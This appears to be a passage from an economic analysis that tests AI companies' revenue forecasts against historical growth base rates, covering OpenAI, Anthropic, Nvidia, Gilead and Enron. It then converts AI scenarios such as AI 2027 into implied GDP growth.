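Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, applied the method to OpenAI. In the autumn of 2025, the company forecast revenue of $145 billion in 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, or growth of 108% a year. They compared this forecast with the growth of US listed companies from 1950 to 2024 that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. None of the 18,897 five-year periods in the sample had growth that fast. Growth averaged 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points.

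OpenAI expected about $13 billion in revenue in 2025, which meant that much of the extraordinary growth had already happened. Mauboussin and Callahan therefore repeated the test starting from 2025, using the company's forecast of $200 billion for 2030. Reaching that forecast would require revenue to grow 72.7% a year. In over 16,400 five-year periods, no company with starting revenue of $6.5 billion or more had grown that fast. OpenAI's later forecast of more than $280 billion for 2030 would require even faster growth.

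The large sample sizes make these results look more decisive than they are. The 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, and they overlap. For example, a company's growth from 2001 to 2006 shares four years with its growth from 2002 to 2007. If something has never happened in N independent trials, a common rule of thumb is that its probability is probably below 3/N. That limit is 0.016% if each period counts as a trial and 0.13% if each company does.

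Counting standard deviations can also make very fast growth seem rarer than it is. Mauboussin and Callahan put OpenAI's forecast about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, but they note that growth rates do not follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If they did, about three cases in a million would fall between 55% and 60% a year. The actual share was about one in a thousand, several hundred times higher.

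On the other hand, the 2016 tables make no adjustment for mergers, which makes OpenAI's projected growth look less unusual by comparison. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up to the OpenAI analysis, found that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies. A forecast that exceeds their records without acquisitions is even further beyond what companies have achieved on their own. The follow-up also states that past results do not make OpenAI's projected growth unachievable.

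### Nvidia, vaccines, hepatitis C and mergers

A few companies have grown fast enough at a large size to look like precedents for the AI companies. Their reported revenue gives very different pictures after one year and after three:

| Company | Starting year | Starting revenue | Growth factor after 1 year | Growth factor after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | year to January 2023 | $27.0bn | 2.3 | 8.0 |
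| Moderna | 2020 | $0.8bn | 23 | 8.5 |
| Pfizer | 2020 | $41.7bn | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Gilead | 2013 | $11.2bn | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Nvidia is the only one of the four that kept growing rapidly at this scale. Its revenue rose from $27.0 billion to $60.9 billion, then to $130.5 billion, and then, according to the investor Tunguz, to about $215 billion. Revenue doubled each year on average over those three years, though growth slowed to about 65% in the last. Companies of its starting size almost never grow that fast. Over the five years after the year to January 2021, when revenue was $16.7 billion, growth averaged about 67% a year, slightly below the 72.7% that OpenAI needed from 2025.

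Nvidia does not belong in a record of growth before the AI boom, because its growth is part of the boom. Its customers buy chips largely because they or their investors expect AI revenue to grow, so citing Nvidia as evidence that AI revenue can grow this fast would be partly circular. Nvidia is better evidence of how fast supply can grow, because factories, packaging plants and data centres kept up with an eightfold rise in its sales over three years. Part of that rise, however, came from higher prices rather than more chips.

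The COVID-19 vaccine makers belong in the record of single-year revenue growth. Moderna's revenue rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, and that of Pfizer, which sold its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, nearly doubled from over $40 billion. Governments, the main buyers, had ordered in advance, and almost everyone in the world was a potential recipient. Demand then collapsed as the emergency passed. Moderna's revenue was down to $3.2 billion by 2024, so its growth over four years averaged 41% a year, compared with more than 2,000% in the first year.

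Vaccines show that a company can multiply its sales more than twentyfold in a year when the whole world wants its product at once, but they don't support a scenario in which a company triples its revenue three years in a row.

Gilead is a closer match, since it was already a large company and sold to health systems under ordinary commercial conditions. Its drug Sovaldi, which cures most cases of hepatitis C, went on sale in December 2013. Gilead's total revenue rose from $11.2 billion that year to $24.9 billion in 2014 and $32.6 billion in 2015, an average of 71% a year. Gilead had bought the drug's developer before the drug had any sales, so the purchase itself added almost nothing to revenue.

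Gilead's revenue then declined to $22.1 billion by 2018, about twice the 2013 figure, as cured patients no longer needed treatment, competitors entered the market and prices fell. Competition and falling prices might also reduce an AI company's revenue, but its customers do not stop needing its product once it has worked.

The comparison should exclude growth by merger unless the narrative includes a merger. When AOL merged with Time Warner, its revenue rose almost fivefold, from less than $8 billion in 2000 to $38.2 billion in 2001, but the combined revenue of the two businesses grew by only about 6%. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) therefore considered only organic growth, meaning growth without acquisitions, when it looked for a match for Anthropic's growth. It found none in any industry or era, including oil and wartime manufacturing.

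### What counts as a company, and in which dollars

The record for the fastest revenue growth depends on which companies are counted. For example, each change to that definition produces a different record holder for the time taken to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue.

| Reference class | Fastest case | Years from $10 billion to $100 billion | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
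| US companies, Epoch AI's list | Tesla and Meta | 7 | 39% |
| US companies, counting a second climb | Apple | 6 | 47% |
| Companies anywhere, including private ones | ByteDance | under 6 | over 47% |
| Product lines within companies | iPhone | 5 | 58% |
| Failed companies included | Enron | 4 | 78% |

Apple's sales grew from $13.9 billion in its 2005 financial year to $108.2 billion in 2011. Its growth looks slower if counted from when it first passed $10 billion, in the 1990s, before its sales fell by half. ByteDance grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years, so it must have gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in less than six. ByteDance is Chinese and privately owned, and would be missing from both of Mauboussin's samples, which cover listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private during their fastest growth, so a sample of listed companies may systematically leave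 out the companies most like them.

Some of the leading AI developers are parts of larger companies, so it matters whether the historical record includes divisions. Apple's iPhone sales rose from $13.0 billion in its 2009 financial year to $102.0 billion in 2014, faster growth than any company on Epoch AI's list achieved. A division has an advantage over a start-up because it can use its parent's cash, shops and existing customers, and can grow partly at the expense of the parent's other products. A record set by divisions is therefore a lenient standard for judging a company's growth.

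Mauboussin and Callahan also tested Oracle's forecast that its cloud business would grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. They found no company with at least $5.6 billion of sales that had grown that fast, but noted that they were comparing a division with whole companies. The cloud business was only 17% of Oracle's sales.

Enron, the energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001, reported revenue of $13.3 billion in 1996 and $100.8 billion in 2000. Much of that growth came from gross accounting, since Enron recorded the full value of the energy it traded as revenue rather than its margin on each trade. Enron is a poor precedent, but it shows that a search that starts from today's largest companies can miss one that reached similar revenue sooner and then failed.

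Omitting failed companies distorts the base rates in a different way. Mauboussin and colleagues included companies that no longer exist, but counted a company in the ten-year figures only if it survived for ten years. About half of all public companies disappear within ten years of listing, mostly through mergers. If half the companies in a group dropped out, a published share of 2% would be only 1% of the original group, so base rates for long periods are likely to be too high.

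Inflation makes less difference to very fast growth than to slow growth. If prices rise by 3% a year, OpenAI's forecast growth of 108% becomes 102% in real terms, which is just as unprecedented, while growth of 5% becomes less than 2%. Inflation has a larger effect on starting size. Ten billion dollars in 1975 was worth about $60 billion in 2025. A search that uses the same dollar thresholds throughout therefore compares the giants of the 1970s with much smaller companies today, and finds fewer fast growers among the giants.

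Even the most lenient of these definitions, which counts Enron's inflated sales, gives a record of four years. OpenAI planned to do it in about three years.

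## How AI company revenue has compared with the narratives and the record

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to judge the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly from run rates that the companies announced or insiders leaked. Anthropic then disclosed its recognised revenue for every year since 2023 in a prospectus filed on 26 October 2026, before listing its shares in November. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it tells investors.

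### Revenue from 2023 to late 2026

You and Bye add the two companies' run rates together, because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. The combined growth rate has risen each year:

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth factor a year since the previous date | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| start of 2024 | $2.1bn | | |
| start of 2025 | $6.5bn | 3.1 | 7.4 months |
| start of 2026 | $30bn | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
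| August 2026 | $105bn | 7.5 | 4.1 months |

The two companies have a little more than half of the generative AI market, which the newsletter Exponential View estimates at nearly $200 billion a year.

OpenAI accounted for most of the early growth. It had revenue of $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT. Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to OpenAI's reported revenue run rates from March 2023 to August 2025 and found a break in the growth rate at the end of 2023. The run rate grew 13.8-fold a year before the break and 3.2-fold a year after it, when it rose from $2 billion to $13 billion.

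Anthropic started later and from almost nothing. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The quarterly figures show how unevenly that growth arrived:

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | | |
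| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | 109% | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | 76% | about $3.5bn |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | 48% | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | 132% | about $5.7bn |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | 144% | $6.7bn |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | 47% | $10bn |

Anthropic's third-quarter figures come from its amended prospectus, which Rijo covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Its figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 are the published totals minus the published quarters. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for the second and third quarters of 2026. It also gives growth of 18% in the second quarter, which puts first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 is based on The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which describes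 third-quarter revenue as nearly three times that of a year earlier.

The prospectus also made it possible to check the run rates Anthropic had announced. Dario Amodei had put the run rate at $100 million at the end of 2023 and $1 billion at the end of 2024. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those levels would produce 2024 sales of $391 million, and actual sales were $386 million. For 2025 the same calculation gives $3.6 billion to $3.9 billion, less than the $4.6 billion Anthropic recorded, because growth was faster early in the year than late.

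The run rates that Anthropic announced in 2026 were also roughly in line with its actual revenue. It announced $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, and its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, a pace of $46 billion a year. Willison noted at the time of the May announcement that the writer Ed Zitron had been extremely sceptical of the April figure.

### What the choice of measure does to a comparison

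Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports, from a later amendment to the prospectus, that the company's run rate on 31 October was $81 billion, which is 19% higher.

Timing is enough to explain the gap. The run rate is based mostly on sales in the 28 days to 31 October, and the midpoint of that period is about nine weeks after the quarter's midpoint in mid-August. Growth of 19% in nine weeks is about 9% a month, or a factor of 2.8 a year. That is slower than the growth between the second and third quarters, which was nearly 14% a month.

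A 28-day window is also sensitive to short-term changes. Anthropic warns in the filing that holidays can affect the figure and that it can include sales to customers the company later finds were violating its usage policies. The figure comes from internal data that no outsider has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Comparing a quarter's sales with the run rate at its end also shows when in the quarter growth occurred. If Anthropic had grown steadily by 47% a quarter, its run rate at the end of September would have been about $82 billion. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion, so most of the quarter's growth came early. OpenAI had $10 billion in sales in the same quarter and ended it at a run rate of roughly $50 billion, close to the $48.5 billion that steady growth would have produced.

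OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing for a while. At the end of November, its annualized revenue was again roughly $50 billion, about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. If revenue stays at that level through December, OpenAI could report fourth-quarter sales of $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, even though its sales did not grow during the fourth.

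How a company counts sales through partners can affect its reported revenue even more than timing does. On 29 September, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), Mills put it at $50 billion. The higher figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, because investors had wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's.

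Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. But it decides who appears to be winning:

| Run rate at the end of September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | $50bn (net) | $71bn (gross) | 42% |
| Both gross | nearly $70bn | $71bn | almost none |

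The $20 billion difference also means that partners keep a large share of what they sell. Partner sales cannot exceed OpenAI's gross total of about $70 billion, so partners must keep at least 29% of those sales. The true share is probably much higher, since ChatGPT subscribers mostly pay OpenAI directly.

Growth rates stay about the same after the correction if the starting and ending figures use the same method. Mills reported in September that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion implies a net run rate of about $29 billion at the end of June, and an increase from that to $50 billion is growth of 72%. Comparing the $70 billion with that net figure would give growth of 140%.

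### How the narratives did

When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it estimated that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Most other quantities were behind the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than companies did in the scenario. In July 2026, as more data came in, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress from about 65% of the scenario's pace to about 75%.

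Forecasters who had not written a scenario also underestimated revenue and overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, but they missed revenue by much more than those who had. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted only about half of the combined revenue that the leading AI companies earned in 2025. They expected a score of 88% on the benchmark by the end of the year, and the result was 81%.

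The story's path can be extended to late 2026 by assuming steady growth between its run rates of $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion at the end of 2026:

| Date | *AI 2027* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of 2025 | $18bn | $20bn | $9bn |
| end of September 2026 | $42bn | $50bn | $71bn |
| end of October 2026 | $46bn | | $81bn |
| end of November 2026 | $50bn | $50bn | |

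OpenAI's revenue was ahead of the path in September and level with it by the end of November. Its 2026 sales should total about $35 billion, which matches the figure in the story's panel and is $10 billion below the one in Dean's table.

OpenBrain, however, stands for whichever company leads, and by revenue that is now Anthropic. OpenBrain reaches Anthropic's October 2026 run rate in early April 2027, so Anthropic is about five months ahead of the story. If sales only hold at October's pace, Anthropic will have revenue of about $53 billion in 2026, more than even Dean expected. This comparison overstates Anthropic's lead over the story, because Anthropic's gross figures include its partners' share, while the story's path started from OpenAI's net figures. But partners would have to keep 43% of all of Anthropic's revenue for the rest to be as low as the story's path.

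In the argument over whether OpenBrain's revenue was plausible, the critic on LessWrong expected large businesses to buy slowly and from familiar suppliers. In the year to September 2026, the number of Anthropic customers paying $100,000 or more rose from about 950 to about 11,900, so at least for this product, many businesses bought quickly and from a company much younger than their usual suppliers. The critic was right that OpenAI would not have a near-monopoly on agents. The *AI 2027* team's reply, that a forecast for the leading company is not a forecast for OpenAI, has also held up. The leading company's run rate in October 2026 was four times the leader's at the end of 2025, but a different company was leading by then, and its own run rate had grown ninefold.

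Agents became the main source of growth, as Dean expected. But customers paid this much for agents that were behind the scenario's schedule, so revenue remains a poor measure of how closely AI capabilities are following the scenario.

FutureSearch's unconditional forecast of May 2025 was too low. It put OpenAI's run rate at $39 billion in mid-2027, a level OpenAI passed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's $50 billion in November is still within the forecast's 80% interval, which ended at $70 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner's date of mid-2026 for $100 billion was too early for either company, since Anthropic had reached only about $65 billion by the end of July. His growth rate, applied correctly, gives a date of December 2026. At 9% growth a month, Anthropic would end that month at about $96 billion.

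Amodei had said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year so far. Another year at that rate would take it from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $90 billion at the end of 2026, and with two months left, revenue needed to grow another 11% to get there. OpenAI has also grown faster than the projection it gave investors, which requires average growth of 85% a year to reach $280 billion in 2030. If its sales grow about 170% in 2026, they would then need to grow about 68% a year for the next four years, and hardly any companies that large have grown that fast.

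### Which company records have fallen

You and Bye write that both companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. That is true of growth over one year, but most of the records for longer periods still stand because neither company has been large for long enough to break them.

| Measure, in recognised revenue | Earlier fast cases | Position in December 2026 |
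|---|---|---|
| One year's growth from about $4bn or more, without mergers | Nvidia, 2.3-fold from $27bn; Gilead, 2.2-fold from $11bn | exceeded by Anthropic (at least 7-fold from $4.6bn) |
| One year's growth from just under $1bn | Moderna, 23-fold | not broken |
| Three years' growth from over $25bn | Nvidia, 8-fold | too early to test |
| $1bn to $100bn | ByteDance, 6 years | not yet reached |
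| $10bn to $100bn | Enron, 4 years; iPhone, 5; Tesla and Meta, 7 | not yet reached |

Anthropic's record for one-year revenue growth holds even without an estimate for the fourth quarter. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. By comparison, AOL's revenue grew less than fivefold even when it merged with Time Warner. Anthropic's record also holds without gross counting. If partners had kept half of its revenue in 2026 and none in 2025, its nine-month revenue would still have been 3.6 times its 2025 total.

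OpenAI's revenue is growing about 2.7-fold in 2026, from $13 billion, which is faster than Gilead grew from a similar size. The comparison with Nvidia's 2.3-fold growth is harder because Nvidia started with twice as much revenue. Nvidia also added far more revenue in dollars. Its sales rose by about $85 billion in its latest financial year, while Anthropic is on course to add less than $50 billion in 2026.

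The record for growing from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue could be broken soon. Anthropic's annual sales first exceed $10 billion in 2026. If its 2027 sales average 23% above October's pace, they will reach $100 billion one year later. OpenAI passed $10 billion in 2025, so it would have to reach $100 billion by 2028 to beat Enron's four years, which relied on inflated revenue, and by 2031 to beat Tesla and Meta. Reaching it by 2028 would also beat ByteDance's six years from $1 billion to $100 billion, since OpenAI passed $1 billion in 2023.

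The five-year comparison that Mauboussin and Callahan made for OpenAI can't be settled before 2029 either, but much of the growth has already happened. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024. If it sold $35 billion in 2026 and that amount each year through 2029, its growth over the five years would average 57% a year. Only about one in a thousand past cases fell between 55% and 60%. OpenAI could reach that average without growing after 2026, but it would have to keep its revenue from falling, which Moderna and Gilead did not manage.

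### A lasting trend or one burst

You and Bye offer two explanations for the surge of 2026. The first is that frontier AI does not mature as other technologies have, because it is on its way to automating the whole economy and each improvement in the models brings in new demand. The second is that coding agents became useful enough, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, that customers rushed to adopt them, and growth will slow once most of the likely customers have them.

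You and Bye cite the launch of ChatGPT as a precedent for a burst. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then about threefold in 2024. They point out that a growth curve is often a series of such bursts, so the two explanations differ mainly in how many more thresholds AI has left to cross. The next ones might be agents that can handle large projects, or office work outside programming.

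The autumn figures came out after You and Bye's article, so they provide a fair test. If OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of October, the combined run rate was then $131 billion, up from $105 billion in August. Depending on the exact date of the August figure, it was growing by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 a year, compared with 7.5 earlier in 2026. You and Bye had already seen signs of this slowdown. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again. At the autumn growth rate, doubling would take eight or nine months.

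The fast growth of early 2026 was therefore temporary, but that does not mean the longer trend has ended. From the start of 2024 to the start of 2026, the two companies' combined run rate grew by a factor of 3.8 a year. At that pace, it would have reached $91 billion at the end of October. The actual figure was 44% higher, so the companies could stop growing until early February 2027 and still be on the trend of 2024 and 2025.

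A slow quarter has been followed by faster growth before. Anthropic's revenue grew by 48% in the fourth quarter of 2025, almost exactly as much as in the third quarter of 2026, but demand was not running out, and revenue grew by 132% and 144% in the first two quarters of 2026. Growth in Anthropic's run rate is even noisier. The run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion over August and September, about 4.5% a month, and then by 14% in October. Annualized, those two rates are factors of 1.7 and 4.9.

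Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and price cuts and discounts explain very little of the change. They reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan, but without them it would still have grown by only 52%. A shortage of chips may explain more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company with too few customers would have little reason to do that, although some of the chips may have gone to training new models.

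OpenAI's stall looks more specific to the company. Forlini attributes it partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and describes growing competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If customers moved to Google or Amazon, the combined total no longer includes their spending and understates how fast the market grew. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, also reports that insiders blame customers who have not increased their spending, which is what one would expect if demand were close to saturation.

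Existing customers seem to have provided most of Anthropic's growth, so whether they keep spending more is central. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which usually means that customers from a year earlier now spend, as a group, about nine times what they did then. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the year, so if the measure covers all its customers, roughly three quarters of current revenue comes from those it had a year earlier. This growth can continue without new customers as long as better models give existing ones more to do, but it can also reverse quickly, because much of the revenue depends on usage rather than fixed subscriptions.

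Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, treats the third-quarter slowdown as the biggest open question about the company. Anthropic can easily pay for the computing power it has promised to buy if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but it could struggle if demand for its coding agent and other products is nearly saturated.

Anthropic's computing commitments imply that it expects much more growth. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which is less than October's run rate, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, that averages about $117 billion a year. Computing took 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If that share holds, the contracts signed so far imply sales of around $240 billion a year in the late 2020s, about three times October's run rate. That growth would be extraordinary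 for any earlier company of Anthropic's size, but far slower than its own recent growth. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and benchmark scores keep rising too. They expect this even if the models stop improving at that point. Combined revenue was $131 billion a year at the end of October 2026. It would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 a year to reach $300 billion by August 2027, which is within the range of the autumn's slower pace.

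## Finding the GDP and sector output a narrative implies

Revenue measures only what AI companies sell. Many AI narratives also include a claim about the whole economy, which may be a GDP growth rate, an output figure or doubling time for one sector, or a description of what AI can do. Calculating GDP from a growth rate takes only a few conversions. Calculating it from a sector's doubling time also requires the sector's share of GDP, and estimating it from a description of capabilities requires a full economic model, with assumptions that are rarely in the narrative.

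### Stated growth rates

Even a stated growth rate needs a place, a period and a definition before anyone can compare it with a record. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to growth. They run from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year, but the figures do not all measure the same thing. Four of the best known are from Goldman Sachs, the economists Korinek and Suh, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI:

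| Forecast | Date | Place | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | US | 1.5 points a year more labour productivity growth | ten years after wide adoption |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | a simulated economy | GDP growth of 18% a year | full automation within 20 years |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | US | 0.07 points a year more total factor productivity growth | ten years |
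| GATE | March 2025 | world | GDP growth of 30% a year | by 2035 |

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. When it rises, GDP usually rises by more, because firms also invest more when technology improves. Aghion and Bunel, whose forecast is also in the collection, multiply the productivity gain by about 1.5 to get the gain in output per worker.

Cunningham lists these rates under the heading "annual excess growth", meaning growth on top of what would have happened without AI. But the 18% from Korinek and Suh is total growth, about ten times the normal rate, so adding 2% of ordinary growth to it would overstate the forecast. The rates also depend on the region covered. Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year, less than half of what it expected AI to add to American productivity growth.

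Some scenarios that sound very different imply similar growth rates. In a faster version of Korinek and Suh's scenario, full automation takes five years instead of twenty, and output doubles every four years. That is growth of 19% a year, only slightly more than the 18% in the slower version, so the two versions differ mainly in when that growth starts.

A model's growth rate may also differ from what its authors expect. With some reasonable settings, GATE produced average US growth of 30% a year over the next decade, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, did not personally predict this.

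*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by the group behind *AI 2027*, has the highest growth rate, even though it proposes that the US and China cooperate on roughly a decade of slower, more open AI development. According to a summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, GDP could still "potentially" double every year, so 100% a year is the top of a range.

### A story in which the economy shrinks

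Scenarios with rapid AI progress do not always include rapid growth. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026) is a fictional investor memo dated June 2028. In 2026, companies replace office workers with AI, profits and share prices rise, and nominal GDP repeatedly grows at a "mid-to-high single-digit" annual rate. The displaced workers then spend less. The companies that sell to them protect their profits by buying more AI, which puts more people out of work. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row. A year later, unemployment is 10.2% and American shares are 38% below their peak.

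The early boom is modest in real terms. If the phrase means nominal growth of 5% to 8% and prices rise by 3% a year, real GDP grows by between 1.9% and 4.9%. The range should carry a note that the inflation rate is an assumption.

The memo gives the recession's duration but not its depth. We can narrow the depth a little because real GDP equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and output per hour booms in the memo. If output per hour rose by 4% over a year in which GDP fell by 1%, hours would have to fall by almost 5%, which is roughly what happens when unemployment rises from 5% to 10%. A much deeper recession would require either far more unemployment or an end to the productivity boom. A fall in GDP of a few per cent therefore fits the story, but the entry for GDP growth should still read "below zero".

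### From a doubling time to GDP growth

A sector that doubles in T years grows at an annual rate of 2^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in eighteen months is growth of 59%, and doubling in six months is 300%. To get the effect on GDP, multiply the sector's growth by its share of GDP at the start of the year:

contribution to GDP growth = sector's share of GDP × sector's growth

Suppose a robot industry makes up 2% of an economy and doubles every year, while everything else stands still. If GDP starts at 100, the industry starts at 2 and the rest stays at 98:

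| Year | Industry's output at year's end | GDP at year's end | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 106 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 16 | 114 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 32 | 130 | 14.0% |
| 5 | 64 | 162 | 24.6% |
| 6 | 128 | 226 | 39.5% |

The industry adds 2 percentage points to growth in its first year and about 4 in its second. GDP growth first passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, in the sixth year. The starting share mainly affects the timing. An industry that starts at 0.1% of GDP takes a little over four years to reach 2%, and then follows much the same path. If a narrative gives the doubling time but not the starting size, its date for fast GDP growth is uncertain by years.

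The calculation assumes that prices stay the same, but the price of a fast-growing product usually falls. Statisticians regularly update the weights in real GDP to match spending. If the number of robots doubled every year while their price halved, spending on them would stay at 2% of GDP. The industry would then add about 2 percentage points to growth every year, instead of 2, 4 and 8 points in successive years.

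The compute forecast for *AI 2027* has a milder example. Dean expects chip makers to produce 2.4 times as much AI computing power in 2027 as in 2026, while the cost per unit falls by a quarter. Worldwide spending on AI data centres rises more slowly, from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The 2026 spending is 0.5% of a world GDP of roughly $120 trillion. Multiplying that share by the 140% growth in quantity gives a contribution of about 0.7 percentage points to world growth in 2027. For a single country, the calculation would have to leave out imported chips, which are part of another country's GDP.

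### The robot economy in AI 2027

The race ending of AI 2027 describes GDP mostly in words. GDP is "ballooning" in December 2027, and its growth is "stratospheric" by mid-2028. The scenario gives numbers for robots instead. During 2028, the US and China set up special economic zones where superintelligent AI plans and directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they were self-sufficient, and trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster.

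The doubling time is a judgement based on several comparisons. The human economy doubles every twenty years or so, and China has at times doubled its economy in less than ten. A car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, while some plants and insects double in weeks. The car factory comes closest to the figure in the story, but weight is a rough guide because the factory buys its steel, chips and electricity from other firms. A self-sufficient robot economy would also have to build mines, mills and power stations.

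A million robots a month, at an assumed value added of $50,000 each, would contribute $600 billion a year, or 2% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. The table above then applies from the start of 2029. If the zones' economy doubled once a year, robots would add only about 2 points to American growth in 2029 and 4 in 2030. The zones could contribute more than this, because they also produce factories and weapons and may double faster. But robots cannot account for stratospheric growth in mid-2028, before production has reached a million a month. That growth would have to come mainly from software and services, for which the ending gives no output figures.

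Output in the rest of the economy also changes, because the plan is to convert existing factories to robot production, as the US converted car plants to make aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. If the conversion cut the output of the other 98% of the economy by 3%, GDP would fall by almost 1% in the first year, even though the robot industry doubled.

The most useful figure for GDP comes at the end of the discussion of doubling times, where economic growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32, over a few years. An economy that doubles every twenty years grows by 3.5% a year, and 32 times that is about 112%. Dividing the doubling time by 32 instead gives 7.6 months, which is growth of about 200% a year. Both are fair readings, so the entry should be a range from 110% to 200%. An economy cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing sector, so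 for either rate the robot economy would have to double considerably faster than once a year, which the story allows.

The other ending begins with OpenBrain shutting down its most dangerous model and retraining weaker ones. Congress sends displaced workers payments similar to those made during the COVID pandemic. We can infer from the payments that many people have lost their jobs, but not how much the economy produces.

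### From what AI can do to GDP

When a narrative describes only AI capabilities, the GDP figure depends on who estimates the economic effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% probability to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories and complete coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the study's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, but experts still expected GDP to grow by only around 4% a year. Many writers of AI narratives would expect much faster growth from the same capabilities.

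Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set out the missing steps in a way that others can check. Their framework, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, turns assumptions about AI into paths for American GDP until 2030. They do not attach probabilities to the results. The "substantial" scenario, the middle of their three, works as follows:

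1. Divide all work into tasks, weighted by the wages people earn for them, and estimate the share that AI can affect. In 2030 this is 30%.
2. Multiply by how often people actually use AI for those tasks, which is 40% of the time. AI is then involved in 12% of all work.
3. Multiply by the gain each time. AI raises productivity on these tasks by 57%, which is 0.45 in natural logarithms, and 0.12 × 0.45 is 0.054.
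4. Multiply by labour's share of national income, 60%. Total factor productivity rises by about 3%.
5. Add the effect of investment. In three quarters of cases AI replaces the worker instead of helping, so machines take over the task and the worker can do something else. Firms need more machines for this, and the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. Since capital earns about 40% of income, this adds roughly 5% to GDP.
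6. Subtract the output of people who are still looking for new work. Unemployment rises from 3.8% to 4.6%, which costs about half a per cent of GDP.

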